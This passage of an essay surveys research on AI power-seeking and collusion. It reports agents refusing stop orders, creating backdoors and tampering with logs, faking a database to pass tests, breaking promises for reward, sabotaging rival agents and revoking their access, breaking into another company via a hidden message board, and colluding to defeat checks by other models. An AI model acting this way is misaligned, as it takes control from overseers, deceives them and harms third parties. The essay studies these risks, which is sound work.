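Training an agent to score points raised its power by 64%, which is evidence that optimising a harmless-looking score can also increase power. An artificial conscience, a training penalty on choices that a classifier predicts to be harmful, removed 90% of the extra power but only 11% of the extra points. If the agent had needed the extra power to score well, removing it should have lowered the score more.

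Power and violations are also measured as totals over a whole game, so an agent that survives longer collects more of both. This could partly explain why killing, spying and stealing all rose along with power. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the agent with the conscience scored almost as many points without the same rise.

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues studied the question in language models, comparing models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replication, hacking and deception. Such a comparison can't easily isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also differ in size, data and developer.

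*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) got around this by following one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-Think, through its training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o judged the responses.

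| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25% |
| After learning from pairs | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Step 450 | 36% |
| Step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

Most of this rise came before reinforcement learning began, though Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall. The peak at step 200 is only six tasks above the level at the start of that stage, and the checkpoints on either side are at 34% and 38%, so the peak could easily be noise. GPT-4o and a second judge agreed on just 55% of the responses there, which is close to chance.

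The later fall is better supported, and a 32-billion-parameter version also fell, from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end. A length limit may explain this. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so the later versions may have run out of space before they reached a plan. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that rewarding correct mathematical answers gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources. Training on long tasks among competitors could have a different effect.

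Reinforcement learning did strengthen the pursuit of reward itself in an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task.

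The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Pursuing reward differs from seeking power, but a model that pursues a favorable verdict from its grader could have a reason to take control of the grader. Højmark and colleagues raise this as an extreme possibility, though their promise-breaking test measured much milder behavior.

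Spontaneous power-seeking appears to be rare in routine computer work. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models administer a Linux system and looked for actions that the work didn't require, such as creating backdoors or tampering with logs. Across 2,800 tasks, human reviewers confirmed 40 cases, or 1.4%. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes started on later tasks by itself, apparently out of confusion. Warning models that they would be terminated if they failed too many tests didn't noticeably raise the average.

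Refusing to stop was far more common. When a security alert told the models to abandon their work, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. The alert contained the correct code, but the models replied that the alert was unverified or an attempt to trick them. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking, which is reasonable if the suspicion was sincere. But an owner who urgently needs to stop an agent would have the same problem either way.

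Most of the models also scored higher on specification gaming (passing a test without doing the work behind it) than on power-seeking. GPT-5-mini, for example, built a fake database program that gave the answers the tests expected. Collusion is more like specification gaming than like power-seeking, because both collusion and specification gaming exploit something the objective leaves out. But a colluding agent, unlike one that games a test, gives its owner what the owner wanted.

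### When power is within reach

Anthropic tested agents with ordinary goals in a setting where they could take control from each other. It told three copies of the same model to translate a program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. At first none of them knew about the others.

Over four hours the agents began treating each other as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In many runs one agent won by revoking the others' access. This is power-seeking by the usual definition, and it arose from a harmless instruction to translate a program. This behavior supports the argument's conclusion much better than high prices do.

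Behavior didn't consistently worsen as models became more capable. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

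In a real incident in 2026, agents also went well beyond their task. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board, shared attack methods and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

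### Collusion as a risk in its own right

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* offers another way to classify the pricing results. It distinguishes collusion, where agents cooperate when people need them to compete, from two failures to cooperate: miscoordination, among agents with the same goal, and conflict, among agents with different goals. On this view, collusion is a group problem, and making each agent safe won't necessarily prevent it.

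This fits the pricing experiments better than the comparison with power-seeking. Two pricing agents can each do what their owners ask, stop when told to and use no more resources than they need, and still jointly overcharge buyers. A safety test of each agent alone would not detect the problem. Anderson makes the same point about other properties, citing work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group.

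Collusion could also undermine several proposals for controlling AI systems by having one model check another's work. These proposals fail if the two models cooperate against the people relying on the check. In a simple example, Cahyono's pairs of agents approved work they hadn't verified. If this happened with a more dangerous system, people could lose control of it even if the checking model wasn't seeking power.

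Treating collusion separately also leads to different remedies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts tools that authorities use against human cartels, including penalties, audits and changes to market rules. Another is leniency, which spares the first cartel member to confess from punishment and so gives each member a reason to betray the others. A language model that has agreed on a price by email could report the agreement, but a Q-learning seller has no agreement to report and no way to describe what its table does.

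Penalties are difficult to apply to software. Idowu and colleagues note that it can be hard to establish which agent caused the coordination, and that a developer could escape a ban by changing a model slightly and releasing it under a new name. A rule strict enough to stop all coordination would also block useful cooperation. Most of these tools would do little about a single agent gathering resources by itself.

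Collusion and power-seeking may still have a common cause. Anderson expects that training agents to compete could lead them to exploit other agents and seek power over them. He also reports that Anthropic attributed Claude's lies and cartels in the vending-machine simulation to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. If that is right, the same training could increase both collusion and power-seeking, even if neither leads to the other.
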